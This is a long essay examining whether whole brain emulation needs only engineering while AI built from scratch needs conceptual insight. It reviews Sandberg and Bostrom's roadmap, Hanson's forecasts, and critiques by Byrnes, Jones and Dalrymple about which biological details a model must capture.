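# Does copying a brain need only engineering while AI needs insight?

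## Brain emulation, AI built from scratch, and what the argument claims

Brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. A machine would scan the brain in very fine detail, and a computer would turn the scan into a model of the brain's cells and connections. When run, the model would behave much as the original brain would have. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. Researchers call it "whole brain emulation", and science fiction writers usually call it "uploading".

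Researchers have long counted emulation among the possible routes to human-level AI, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. The main alternative is AI built from scratch, which engineers design or train without copying any particular brain. Some researchers expected emulation to arrive first, partly because they thought it needs bigger and cheaper versions of techniques that laboratories already have, while general AI needs either new ideas that nobody can schedule or software built up over a very long time.

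### Scanning, interpreting and running

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the fullest early plan for copying a brain, in three steps. The paper followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

Brain emulation starts with a scan of a dead brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice, most likely with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, so the workshop participants settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The slicing destroys the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought scanning a living brain in this detail would be much harder.

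The next step is interpretation, in which software lines up the images, repairs distortions and gaps, and traces each neuron from slice to slice (segmentation). It also locates the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. A connectome is only a wiring diagram. To turn it into a model, researchers must add each neuron's cell type, each synapse's strength, and whether each synapse excites or quiets the receiving cell. They also need the update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change state from moment to moment and, through learning, over hours and days.

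Finally, a computer runs the model by repeatedly applying the update rules to every neuron and synapse. It also connects the model to a simulated or robotic body, which sends it sensory signals and receives its muscle commands.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work a little differently. It first lists recording the activity of a living brain, because wiring alone is not enough to determine how often a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse acts. Sandberg and Bostrom had left open how many of these properties researchers could determine from the images.

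The amount of work depends heavily on the animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has some 300 neurons, and biologists had mapped its wiring by 1986. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. A method that works for a whole fly brain would therefore have to handle some 600,000 times as many neurons to work for a human brain.

### Emulation and simulation

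Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation, and they give the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t. A rule f combines that state with an input I to give the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f after translating between the two systems' states. An emulation therefore gets the same results by the same internal steps, which a simulation need not do.

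Taken strictly, this definition would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with very slightly different starting states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the random noise that a living brain copes with. An emulated person would then only have to say something the original might well have said, rather than exactly what the original would have said.

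Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation. The model simulates the diarist and may imitate their style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

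Robin Hanson, an economist who earlier spent nine years in AI research, explains the appeal of brain emulation through the term's origin in computing. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that there are two ways to get an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one to the program, and then move the program across without understanding it. Building AI from scratch resembles rewriting the program, and brain emulation resembles moving it. The analogy supports emulation less than it first appears to, because a programmer writing an emulator has full documentation of the old machine, while for the brain somebody must first work out how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson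 accepts this requirement and thinks emulation needs no other understanding.

AI built from scratch includes hand-written programs and systems that learn from data. It also includes designs that borrow general principles from neuroscience, such as artificial neural networks, because their makers do not copy the wiring of any individual brain. The chatbots and coding agents of 2026 all belong in this category.

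### The objection and the reply

The obvious objection to any forecast about emulated brains is that AI built from scratch will arrive first. Emulating a human brain takes enormous computing power, which could also be used for AI. AI designers can also leave out features the brain has for purely biological reasons, much as aircraft designers left out feathers. Emulation research might even help them. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Nick Bostrom expected that emulation projects would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

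The reply consists of one claim about emulation and another about AI, and either could be true without the other.

The claim that brain emulation needs only scaling fits a later stage than the field had reached in 2008, even in Sandberg and Bostrom's own account. They describe a phase in which researchers have an automated line that turns brain tissue into a working model, and the main task is to apply it to larger and larger brains. Shorter versions of the argument tend to omit an earlier phase, in which researchers have to develop the basic methods and find out how much biological detail a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that the answer could make emulation infeasible. Their plan also depends on assumptions about brains and computers, which they list explicitly.

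The claim about AI is that faster computers will not be enough. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that hardware with roughly the power of a human brain might arrive well before anyone knew how to program it with human-level intelligence. If so, the computing power that makes emulation possible does little for AI designers, who need something else as well. Writers disagree about what that is. Some think the field lacks a fundamental idea, which might come next year or never. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson doubts that there is a grand theory that would make AI easy. He expects software to keep accumulating as it has for 70 years and, based on an informal poll of AI researchers, estimates that human-level AI will take another two to four centuries. He allows roughly one century for emulation.

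### Engineering problems and conceptual insight

The whole argument depends on distinguishing engineering problems from those that need a conceptual insight. As a rough test, a problem is one of engineering if more money, more machines and steady refinement of a method already demonstrated, on however small a scale, would solve it. Otherwise, somebody has to have a new idea about how something works. Sandberg and Bostrom apply much the same test when they consider what investors could do for emulation. They expect that extra funding would fairly easily expand scanning facilities or computer capacity, but would do less to relieve a shortage of neuroscientific understanding.

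Sequencing the human genome is a good example of an engineering problem. By 1977 Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge could reliably read a few hundred letters of DNA at a time. The human genome has about three billion letters. Between 1990 and 2003 the Human Genome Project sequenced most of it by automating essentially the same chemistry and running it on many machines.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives an example from early AI of a problem that needed insight. Some early programs found proofs by trying close to every possible sequence of steps. With five options at each line, a five-line proof means checking 3,125 sequences, which is trivial. A 50-line proof means checking 5 to the power of 50, or about 9 × 10^34. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences every second would need nearly three billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle proofs only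 about four lines longer in the same time. Researchers needed a method that used the structure of a problem to ignore nearly all of the possible sequences, and no amount of hardware could replace it.

Real projects usually need both engineering and insight. The genome project also needed new mathematics and software to join millions of overlapping fragments, and researchers only finished the last 8 per cent or so of the sequence, much of it repetitive, in 2022, using machines that read DNA in a different way. In theorem proving, faster computers did help once better search methods existed. A project can look like pure engineering for years and then reach a problem that the existing method cannot solve, so the test works better on a particular remaining step than on a whole field.

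The test also complicates the claim that AI needs insight. That claim holds if the field lacks a fundamental idea. But the slow accumulation that Hanson describes is mostly ordinary programming, which more programmers ought to speed up at least somewhat, so by the test it is closer to a huge engineering problem than to a missing insight. His case for emulation therefore rests on a comparison of time estimates, about one century for emulation against two to four for AI, and depends less on the contrast between engineering and insight than the usual summary of the argument implies.

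### Who made the argument, and when

The order of arrival mattered to these writers because copies of people would bring human motives with them and could multiply as fast as factories built computers, pushing wages down sharply, whereas AI built from scratch might have motives of almost any kind. The main statements are these:

- **1994.** Hanson suggests that designing intelligence from scratch may be so hard that people learn to model small parts of the brain first.
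- **2008.** Sandberg and Bostrom describe emulation as a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology could reach, and AI as a field with no clear measure of the distance left.
- **2014.** Bostrom writes in The Conversation that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".
- **2016.** Hanson publishes *The Age of Em*, a book-length study of what follows if emulations are the first cheap human-level AI.

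Their forecasts differ. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and in 2014 Bostrom wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first. Only Hanson combined both claims to argue that emulation would arrive first, and he did so tentatively. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that emulation was one of the standard routes by which human-level AI might come in the next century. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it is at least one per cent likely to happen.

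The claim about emulation also appears in the work of sceptics. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that emulation will deliver what its supporters hope for, but he begins by presenting its great attraction as that it needs no conceptual breakthrough. He adds in a footnote that this holds only if neuroscientists can make sense of a connectome without a conceptual breakthrough of their own.

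## The case that a brain can be copied without being understood

Anyone who tried to emulate a brain would at least know what success looked like, because the original already exists and observers could compare its behaviour with the copy's. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a series of partial successes that a laboratory could use to measure its progress. The first are an inventory of the parts in brain tissue and a complete scan of one brain, which together make a database of that brain. A model that runs on the database might then sleep and wake as a brain does. A better model would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species, and a better one still would have most of the individual's memories and skills.

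AI had no such series in 2008. A computer had beaten the world chess champion eleven years earlier, but researchers disagreed about whether this had brought them much closer to human-level AI.

Copying a brain is a clear goal, but it may be out of reach. Sandberg and Bostrom thought extrapolations of current technology could achieve it. Whether they were right depends on how much of the brain anyone has to understand before copying it.

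### Parts and rules

Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and what its processor does with them. It ignores the electric currents in the chips because the old programs do not depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom hope to treat the brain the same way, tracking neurons and synapses and ignoring most of what the molecules do.

Sandberg and Bostrom's "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, from functional understanding, which covers why it is organised that way and what it contributes to thought. Its section "Little need for whole-system understanding" proposes that an emulation needs a complete database of the details and the local update rules, but very little functional understanding. Researchers could in principle know every component and interaction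 without learning how these produce intelligence.

One example is a theory that the brain joins separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons oscillate together. If the theory is right and the oscillations arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, then a correct model of the neurons will oscillate too. The model's builders don't need to know that the oscillations matter, or even that they exist. This is what Sandberg (2013) means in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* by copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

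Every person's wiring is different, so each emulation needs its own scan, but neuroscientists would have to work out the update rules only once for each type of cell. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay that draws on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers set during training. A file of weights needs a program to run it, but the same program can run any number of these files.

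In an interview, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists cannot explain them. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. Engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain, and he regards an emulation as a replacement for the brain's own signal processing. To design the cochlear implant, for example, which does the job of a damaged inner ear, engineers had to know what signals the auditory nerve carries, but not how the brain understands speech. But the patient's brain spends months learning to interpret the implant's rather crude signals, whereas an emulation would contain no living tissue to compensate for its errors.

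In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum uses dates to explain the appeal of copying a brain without understanding it. He cites Sandberg's 2014 estimate that emulation has an even chance of arriving by 2064, and writes that nobody could seriously expect anything near a full understanding of the brain by then. If both judgments are right, emulation can arrive by 2064 only if it doesn't require a full understanding.

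### The assumptions and what fails without them

Sandberg and Bostrom took some care to make their proposal testable. They quote the writer Nick Szabo, who holds that anyone who designs a technology that nobody can yet build should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. Their list includes the assumption that a computer can in principle calculate whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. Four other assumptions on the list concern how much understanding a copy needs.

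One assumption behind brain emulation is what Sandberg and Bostrom call non-organicism, the idea that knowing the brain's parts and their interactions is enough, without a total understanding of the brain. If it is false, a map and a set of update rules will not make a working copy, and emulation has to wait for a theory of the whole brain. Emulation would then lose its supposed advantage over AI built from scratch, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect that anyone with such a theory could probably use it to build AI.

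Scale separation is the assumption that behaviour at one level of detail can be predicted without modelling everything below it. A laser is a standard example. Its light comes from a huge number of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but physicists can predict how the beam grows and fades from a few large-scale quantities. The assumption fails for turbulent water, where small eddies keep altering large ones, so a forecaster cannot ignore the small ones.

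Nobody knew in 2008 whether the brain was more like the laser or the water. Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's response to a sensation, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. These results count against models that average over groups of neurons, but not against a model that includes every neuron. The more important question is what such a model can omit from inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that it might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple description of how the synapse affects signals, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They propose to find out by trial and error, modelling small pieces of tissue at several levels of detail and comparing each model with the tissue. They accept that if no suitable level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible, though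 researchers could still model particular phenomena in the brain.

Even if a suitable level exists, researchers have to understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately. Sandberg and Bostrom call this component tractability. Without that understanding, researchers could have a perfect map of a brain but no rules for running it. The claim that a brain can be copied without being understood is therefore limited, because emulation requires no theory of memory or language but does require an accurate account of every type of neuron and synapse.

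Patient cataloguing can supply some of the knowledge a brain emulation needs. In 2003, between 150 and 200 of the receptors that human cells use to detect chemical signals had not been matched to a chemical, and by 2008 laboratories were matching seven or eight of them a year. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore reported that the work might take about another 20 years and reveal about 50 new transmitters. Few predictions about AI research at the time had such a definite basis. But an emulation also needs a quantitative model of what each transmitter does to the cells around it, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a sizeable challenge.

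The fourth assumption, simulation tractability, is that a practical computer can run the model. If this is false, emulation remains possible in principle but has no practical use. The assumption conflicts somewhat with scale separation, because a more detailed model is less likely to omit something important but needs more computing power.

Sandberg and Bostrom consider thirteen complications that might upset the plan, and informally rate how likely each is to matter and how much trouble it would cause. The ratings are encouraging, because they consider the most troublesome complications, such as quantum computation in neurons, very unlikely to matter. They think an emulation must very likely include both short-term synaptic changes and undiscovered chemical signals, but they expect these to be minor problems. Their rating of the undiscovered signals as minor is hard to reconcile with the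 sizeable challenge they describe elsewhere. It makes sense only as a judgment about programming, since adding a chemical to a simulation is easy once somebody has learned what it does.

A scan of a dead brain records its structure but loses any information that existed only as electrical activity. Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who were still themselves after recovering from near-drowning in cold water, although their brain activity had stopped for a time. Structure alone must therefore preserve most of what makes a person, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation would probably forget only the period just before the scan. This is good evidence that the information survives in the tissue, but it does not show that a microscope can read it.

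### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, a workshop participant, proposed a scale for how detailed a brain model is, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Level 1 is the least detailed.

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in traditional AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
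| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents in each part of the cell |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | Also the ways in which proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Also where those complexes lie inside the cell |
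| 10 | Also the positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Each level down the table requires less understanding of the brain but more data and computing power. At level 1 a modeller has to know what each part of the brain computes, which is much the same knowledge AI researchers lack. At level 10 the modeller relies mostly on well-established physics, but has to record where every molecule is and calculate how they all move. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 operations a second at level 4, 10^25 at level 6 and 10^43 at level 10.

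Bostrom describes the extreme case in *Superintelligence*. A computer could in principle simulate a brain by applying the equations of quantum mechanics to every particle in it. This would require no knowledge of biology, but it would take impossible amounts of data and computing power. He argues that the better the scanners and computers are, the less theory researchers need.

In an informal poll by Sandberg and Bostrom, most workshop participants expected an emulation to need something between level 4 and level 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture the differences between individual brains. The first emulations might have to be more detailed than later ones, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out.

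The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are presumably more sympathetic to it than most. The choice of respondents seems to matter a lot. In a later survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on general AI chose brain emulation, compared with none of those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

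Even the majority's range is wide. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a level 6 model needs ten million times as much computing power as a level 4 model. The range also lies in the middle of the table, where physics alone does not supply the update rules. Building a level 5 model requires knowing which ion channels each part of a neuron has and how they open and close, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe this branch of biophysics as complex. No foreseeable computer could run a model at the levels that require the least biology.

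### Research first, scaling second

In the research phase of Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, scientists must determine whether scale separation holds and which level of detail to use. They also test, on tissue whose behaviour they already know, whether software can deduce what a neuron or synapse does from its appearance in a scan. They then compile a complete inventory of a small nervous system, including its cells' electrical properties and connections.

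The phase ends once the automated line from tissue to working model is running. Scaling can then begin, perhaps with a roundworm, then an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The insect or snail would be an especially informative test, because researchers could train the animal before scanning it and check whether the copy responded as the animal had learned to.

Only the scaling phase is strictly engineering, and in 2008 nobody had built such a line for even a small piece of tissue. Biologists still lacked detailed measurements of how neurons behave electrically even in the roundworm, whose wiring they had long known. Anyone who said in 2008 that emulation needed only engineering was therefore predicting that the research phase would go well.

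The prediction was defensible. Scientists can do most of the research on small pieces of tissue or on tiny animals. The open questions are fairly precise, and experiments can answer them without a theory of thought. AI researchers in 2008 could not have written a comparable list of what they needed to find out. But the project would end if experiments showed that the brain lacks scale separation.

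Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, because researchers need theories to recognise which data matter and to judge whether a simulation is working. They favour practising on the retina, partly because scientists understand it fairly well. Other heavily studied systems, such as the hippocampus, look less suitable because nobody has properly described their inputs, outputs and function, so a team would struggle to tell whether its copy worked correctly.

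Funding is another difficulty. Money does less for neuroscience than for microscopes and computers, and Sandberg and Bostrom also consider who else would pay for each technology. Computers have a huge commercial market, and microscopy has at least research and some niche uses. But hardly anyone outside emulation needs to handle very large numbers of brain slices, or to identify every cell and synapse automatically and estimate its properties. Sandberg and Bostrom find these problems the hardest to forecast because few researchers work on them. This is a problem for the argument, since part of emulation's appeal was that people could plan it, unlike AI.

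How predictable the last stage of brain emulation would be depends on which technology matures last. If computing power or scanning speed is the final obstacle, progress depends largely on spending, and emulations of larger and larger animals would give the public some warning. If the neuron models are the final obstacle, the change could be sudden. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that produces only something like an epileptic seizure until somebody fixes the last flaw and it becomes coherent. Researchers might not know beforehand how many flaws remained or how long they would take to fix, so a forecaster would find this hard to distinguish from waiting for an insight.

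The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the 2007 workshop, is harsher in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says the participants mostly agree that Sandberg and Bostrom's paper was not a real roadmap. He argues that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address how to work out the behaviour of an unknown system, which he considers fundamental to deciding how much detail a model needs. This is a little unfair, since Sandberg and Bostrom do name deducing function from scans as one of their main uncertainties, though they leave the solution to later research.

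In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a sufficiently detailed simulation of an individual brain could not behave just as the original would. This view is compatible with thinking that building the simulation will take several new ideas.

### Bostrom's and Hanson's shorter versions

In The Conversation, Bostrom briefly states that emulation needs no deep new theory, but he leaves out the research phase. His outline goes straight from mapping neural connections to combining the map with models of the various types of neuron, as though those models would already be available. In *Superintelligence*, from the same year, he also writes that no fundamental breakthrough is necessary, but adds that researchers do have to understand how the brain's basic computing elements behave. He thought that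 reasonable models already existed for many types of neuron and that researchers would need to expand the collection greatly. On this view, the remaining neuroscience is a large amount of work of a familiar kind.

The book also contains a more cautious claim, that emulation relies less on theoretical insight and more on technology than AI does. This claim is easier to defend because it can be true even if emulation needs some insight.

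In 2014, Bostrom thought he could rule out emulation for about fifteen years because he could name the technologies it still lacked. He could not rule out AI in the same way, since it was possible, though unlikely, that somebody would have the right idea and program it on an ordinary computer. He had made a similar distinction in a short 2009 essay for the website Edge, where he judged that approaches inspired by biology were more certain to succeed eventually, but that an approach unlike the brain, or a mixture of the two, might well succeed earlier.

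In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson reduces the project to three requirements: plenty of cheap, fast parallel computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail to show which cells connect to which, and a model of each kind of brain cell. The computers and scanners are machines, and both would plausibly improve with more money and steady refinement. The cell models are scientific knowledge, and requiring them amounts to requiring component tractability.

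This requirement is also demanding, because a cell's internal state changes over days as well as milliseconds. If the models reproduced a neuron's firing but not the slow changes that underlie learning, the emulation might hold a sensible conversation but not remember it the next day.

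## The case that copying a brain needs insight too

Critics of the copying argument think that brain cells contain many details like the slow changes behind learning, that nobody knows which of them matter, and that finding out will take new ideas. They want insight into which features of cells affect behaviour and what each feature does. This is different from a theory of intelligence, which would explain how a brain understands a sentence or makes a plan, and which Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson all think an emulation can do without. Supporters of emulation partly concede that they need the biological insight, but they tend to regard getting it as a large cataloguing job.

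According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a simulation of an old video-game chip and knocked out its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. They found 1,565 transistors that none of the three games needed and 1,560 that all three needed to load. Neither this nor the other neuroscience methods they tried gave them a meaningful understanding of the chip. The simulation could still run the games because its makers had a complete map of the chip and knew exactly what a transistor does, whereas nobody understands neurons that well.

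### What a scan could miss

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, compares two ways of turning a connectome into an emulation. One is to measure how each neuron turns inputs into outputs and run the whole network without knowing what any part of it is for. The program would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, their properties and the types of synapse that connect them. The other is to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithms and write them as readable code, with variable names like "value function". Only the contents, such as one person's memories and beliefs, would come from the scan as unreadable tables of numbers. Byrnes expects copying without reverse engineering to fail. He hopes he is wrong, because a copy that nobody understood would be harder to turn into something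 dangerous.

Byrnes's most detailed example concerns the hormone oxytocin. While a mother suckles her young, neurons in her hypothalamus release a pulse of oxytocin into her blood every few minutes, and each pulse makes the milk flow. The neurons have to fire together to produce a pulse, but no synapses or electrical junctions connect them, so a model of their wiring would contain nothing to synchronise them. They coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem. After experiments had shown that oxytocin acts inside the brain, explaining the reflex took another twenty years. Leng published a computer model of it in 2008.

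Leng's group at least knew what they were trying to reproduce. A team that copied a whole brain without studying its functions would not know to expect the bursts, and might accept a model in which the oxytocin cells fired independently. More wiring diagrams would not have helped, so reproducing the bursts took a conceptual insight, though a small one. A supporter of emulation can fairly reply that modellers now have this insight and can look for the same mechanism elsewhere. But nobody knows how many similar surprises remain.

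Another of Byrnes's examples shows how a modeller could misread good data. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid the taste. A 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum seems to explain how the brain connects the taste to the later sickness. In part of the cortex, a new taste sets off two chemical processes inside neurons within about half an hour. One ends after three hours and the other after eight, and signals of nausea presumably interact with them in the meantime. If a laboratory applies a signal to such a neuron and records its response over the next few seconds, the response may depend on whether the animal tried a new food five hours earlier. A modeller who doesn't know about the meal would mistake the difference for noise and average it out.

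An emulated person could manage without learned food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking uses similar mechanisms. People seem to find it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one they haven't thought about since yesterday. He recalls reading about a possible molecular cause but could not find the paper, so his evidence that thinking depends on such mechanisms is much weaker than his evidence that they exist.

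The lobster is a more ambiguous case. About thirty neurons control the rhythms of its stomach, and biologists have long known how they connect. Byrnes quotes a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, which reports that decades of recording and modelling have not fully revealed how the circuit works. He says he has not checked this. Much of the passage is about explaining the circuit, which supporters of emulation say they do not need to do. But it also reports that the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, because cells change their composition and function over time. If so, knowing a neuron's type is not enough to model it, and each scan must also capture the cell's current state.

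Byrnes also questions whether cataloguing parts is less work than understanding circuits. He suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of parts as kinds of circuits, whereas supporters of copying assume that it builds a great variety of circuits from a few kinds of parts. In the thalamus, for example, some junctions connect three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. He argues that the brain can have at most a few thousand kinds of circuits, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them and the rest of the body. This partly weakens his case, since the same limit presumably applies to kinds of parts, and a catalogue of a few thousand parts could be finished, though it would take a long time.

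Some of the entries could be very hard to complete. Many receptors set off a chain of chemical reactions in the cell rather than simply letting ions in. The chain may change how the neuron learns, which genes it uses or which signalling chemicals it makes, and may do so over almost any length of time. Byrnes thinks modellers would have to work out these chains by experiment for every neuron that has them.

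His most important argument is about recognising mistakes. If a simulation does not match the recordings, a researcher who knows what the circuit is for can judge whether a missing chemical matters, and perhaps find a simpler substitute. Without that knowledge, the researcher can tell only that something is wrong. Understanding what a circuit does may therefore be the most practical way to find out which of its details matter, and the two kinds of insight are harder to separate in a brain than in a video-game chip.

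Byrnes still considers mapping a human connectome the hard, slow and expensive part, and both of his routes need it. But the route he favours would give emulation little lead over other AI, because once researchers had published the brain's algorithms, other people could modify them or train new systems with them. He guesses that the lead would last a couple of years at most.

### Where a model can stop

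Hanson expects most biological detail not to matter. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he argues that brains evolved to process signals robustly, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else inside it. Artificial eyes and ears suggest that this is true of the senses. If it is also true of the whole brain, a model can follow the signals and ignore the rest.

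The physicist Richard Jones draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014), he compares simulating a brain with simulating the processor in a mobile phone. No two chips have quite the same arrangement of atoms, and no computer could simulate all of those atoms. But engineers can still predict a chip's output almost perfectly, because they designed its circuits with sharp thresholds that stop small physical differences from affecting the result. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect the way it processes information to be so cleanly separated from its physical details. Information passing through a brain also keeps changing its physical structure, as synapses strengthen and weaken and new connections form.

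Jones argues that living things process information with molecules. A protein changes shape when its surroundings change. An ion channel, for instance, opens in response to a voltage, and a receptor responds when a neurotransmitter binds to it. A protein can also act as a logic gate, producing one chemical only when certain others are present, and that chemical can switch another protein on or off. Networks of these proteins let an amoeba find food, though it has no neurons. Neurons inherited the same machinery and added fast electrical signals. Jones concludes that a true simulation of a brain would have to work at the scale of molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do. He is confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but less sure that uploading will always be impossible.

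The biology is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Transistors work through the movement of electrons, but engineers do not track individual electrons. Physiologists have long predicted nerve impulses with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the average behaviour of many ion channels. Jones knows this, and his better objection is that the numbers that go into such equations differ from synapse to synapse and change with use. Without a molecular account of what sets these numbers, somebody would have to measure them at every synapse, and by his figures a human brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses.

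Jones also speculates that quantum randomness in the forces between molecules might make a mind impossible to copy even in principle. This would matter only if a copy had to make exactly the same choices as the original. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, the copy only has to do something the original might well have done, and a computer can supply its own randomness.

Neither Hanson's argument nor Jones's settles the question. The reliable signals that evolution may favour need not be simple. The oxytocin cells pulse reliably by a mechanism that nobody would have guessed from their wiring. Hanson is also cautious about timing, expecting a detailed understanding of brain cells "within a millennium at the most". That is a reason to think emulation is possible, but not to expect it before human-level AI.

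A more specific argument for ignoring most of the cell is based on speed. The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, makes it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion with Sandberg and the researcher Lisa Thiergart. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so the rest of a fast reaction must be electrical. Voltage differences in brain tissue exist only across membranes, so someone modelling quick thinking can focus on membranes and synapses and ignore the cell's genes and most of its internal chemistry.

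Even then, Dalrymple does not think the wiring is enough. Proteins in the membranes determine how a neuron responds, and he suspects that at least dozens of kinds differ enough to matter. A scan would have to record how densely each kind covers each part of a cell. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that these proteins will be a serious obstacle, and about a 30 per cent chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be one too.

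Several readers of the discussion objected that the speed argument covers only a few seconds of thought. One imagined copying a gifted student at the door of a mathematics olympiad, with synapses that could no longer change, and guessed that the copy would still do well in the exam. Another replied that much of the student's ability came from months of earlier practice. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build on newly learned knowledge would know a lot of string theory but could not write groundbreaking papers. Dalrymple says that copies made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such a copy would fall well short of human-level AI, since much mental work involves learning.

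Supporters can answer many of these objections by modelling the brain in more detail. For example, they can include a chemical if nobody knows whether it matters. But at any level of detail a computer could run, somebody still has to work out what the chemical does. A scanner also has to record it, which can be very expensive.

Dalrymple has made a rough estimate of the cost of scanning a human brain. To label the proteins and see them clearly, technicians would swell the tissue to eleven times its size in each direction, which turns 1,400 cubic centimetres into about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging all of it in ten years would take roughly 600,000 light microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If a neuron's shape and the size of its synapses turned out to predict its proteins, X-ray machines could scan the brain for about $3 billion. Knowing this one fact about cells might therefore cut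 the cost by a factor of 40. To establish it, researchers would first have to label the proteins in samples from every area of the brain.

### Consciousness and useful behaviour

Drawing on the philosophy of mind, Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that anyone who says emulation needs no conceptual breakthrough has already assumed which properties of a brain matter. If the wiring diagram captures them all, copying a brain is a very hard but feasible engineering task. If it does not, nobody knows how much more a copy must include. Anyone who thinks the wiring is enough is assuming a form of functionalism, the view that what makes a mental state a belief, for example, is the job it does and not the material that does it. Mandelbaum finds this view reasonable for beliefs but much less so for experiences such as seeing green.

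Whether a copy would have experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so in principle a computer could be conscious. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the particular machinery of living brains, so if it is right, a computer copy might have no experiences.

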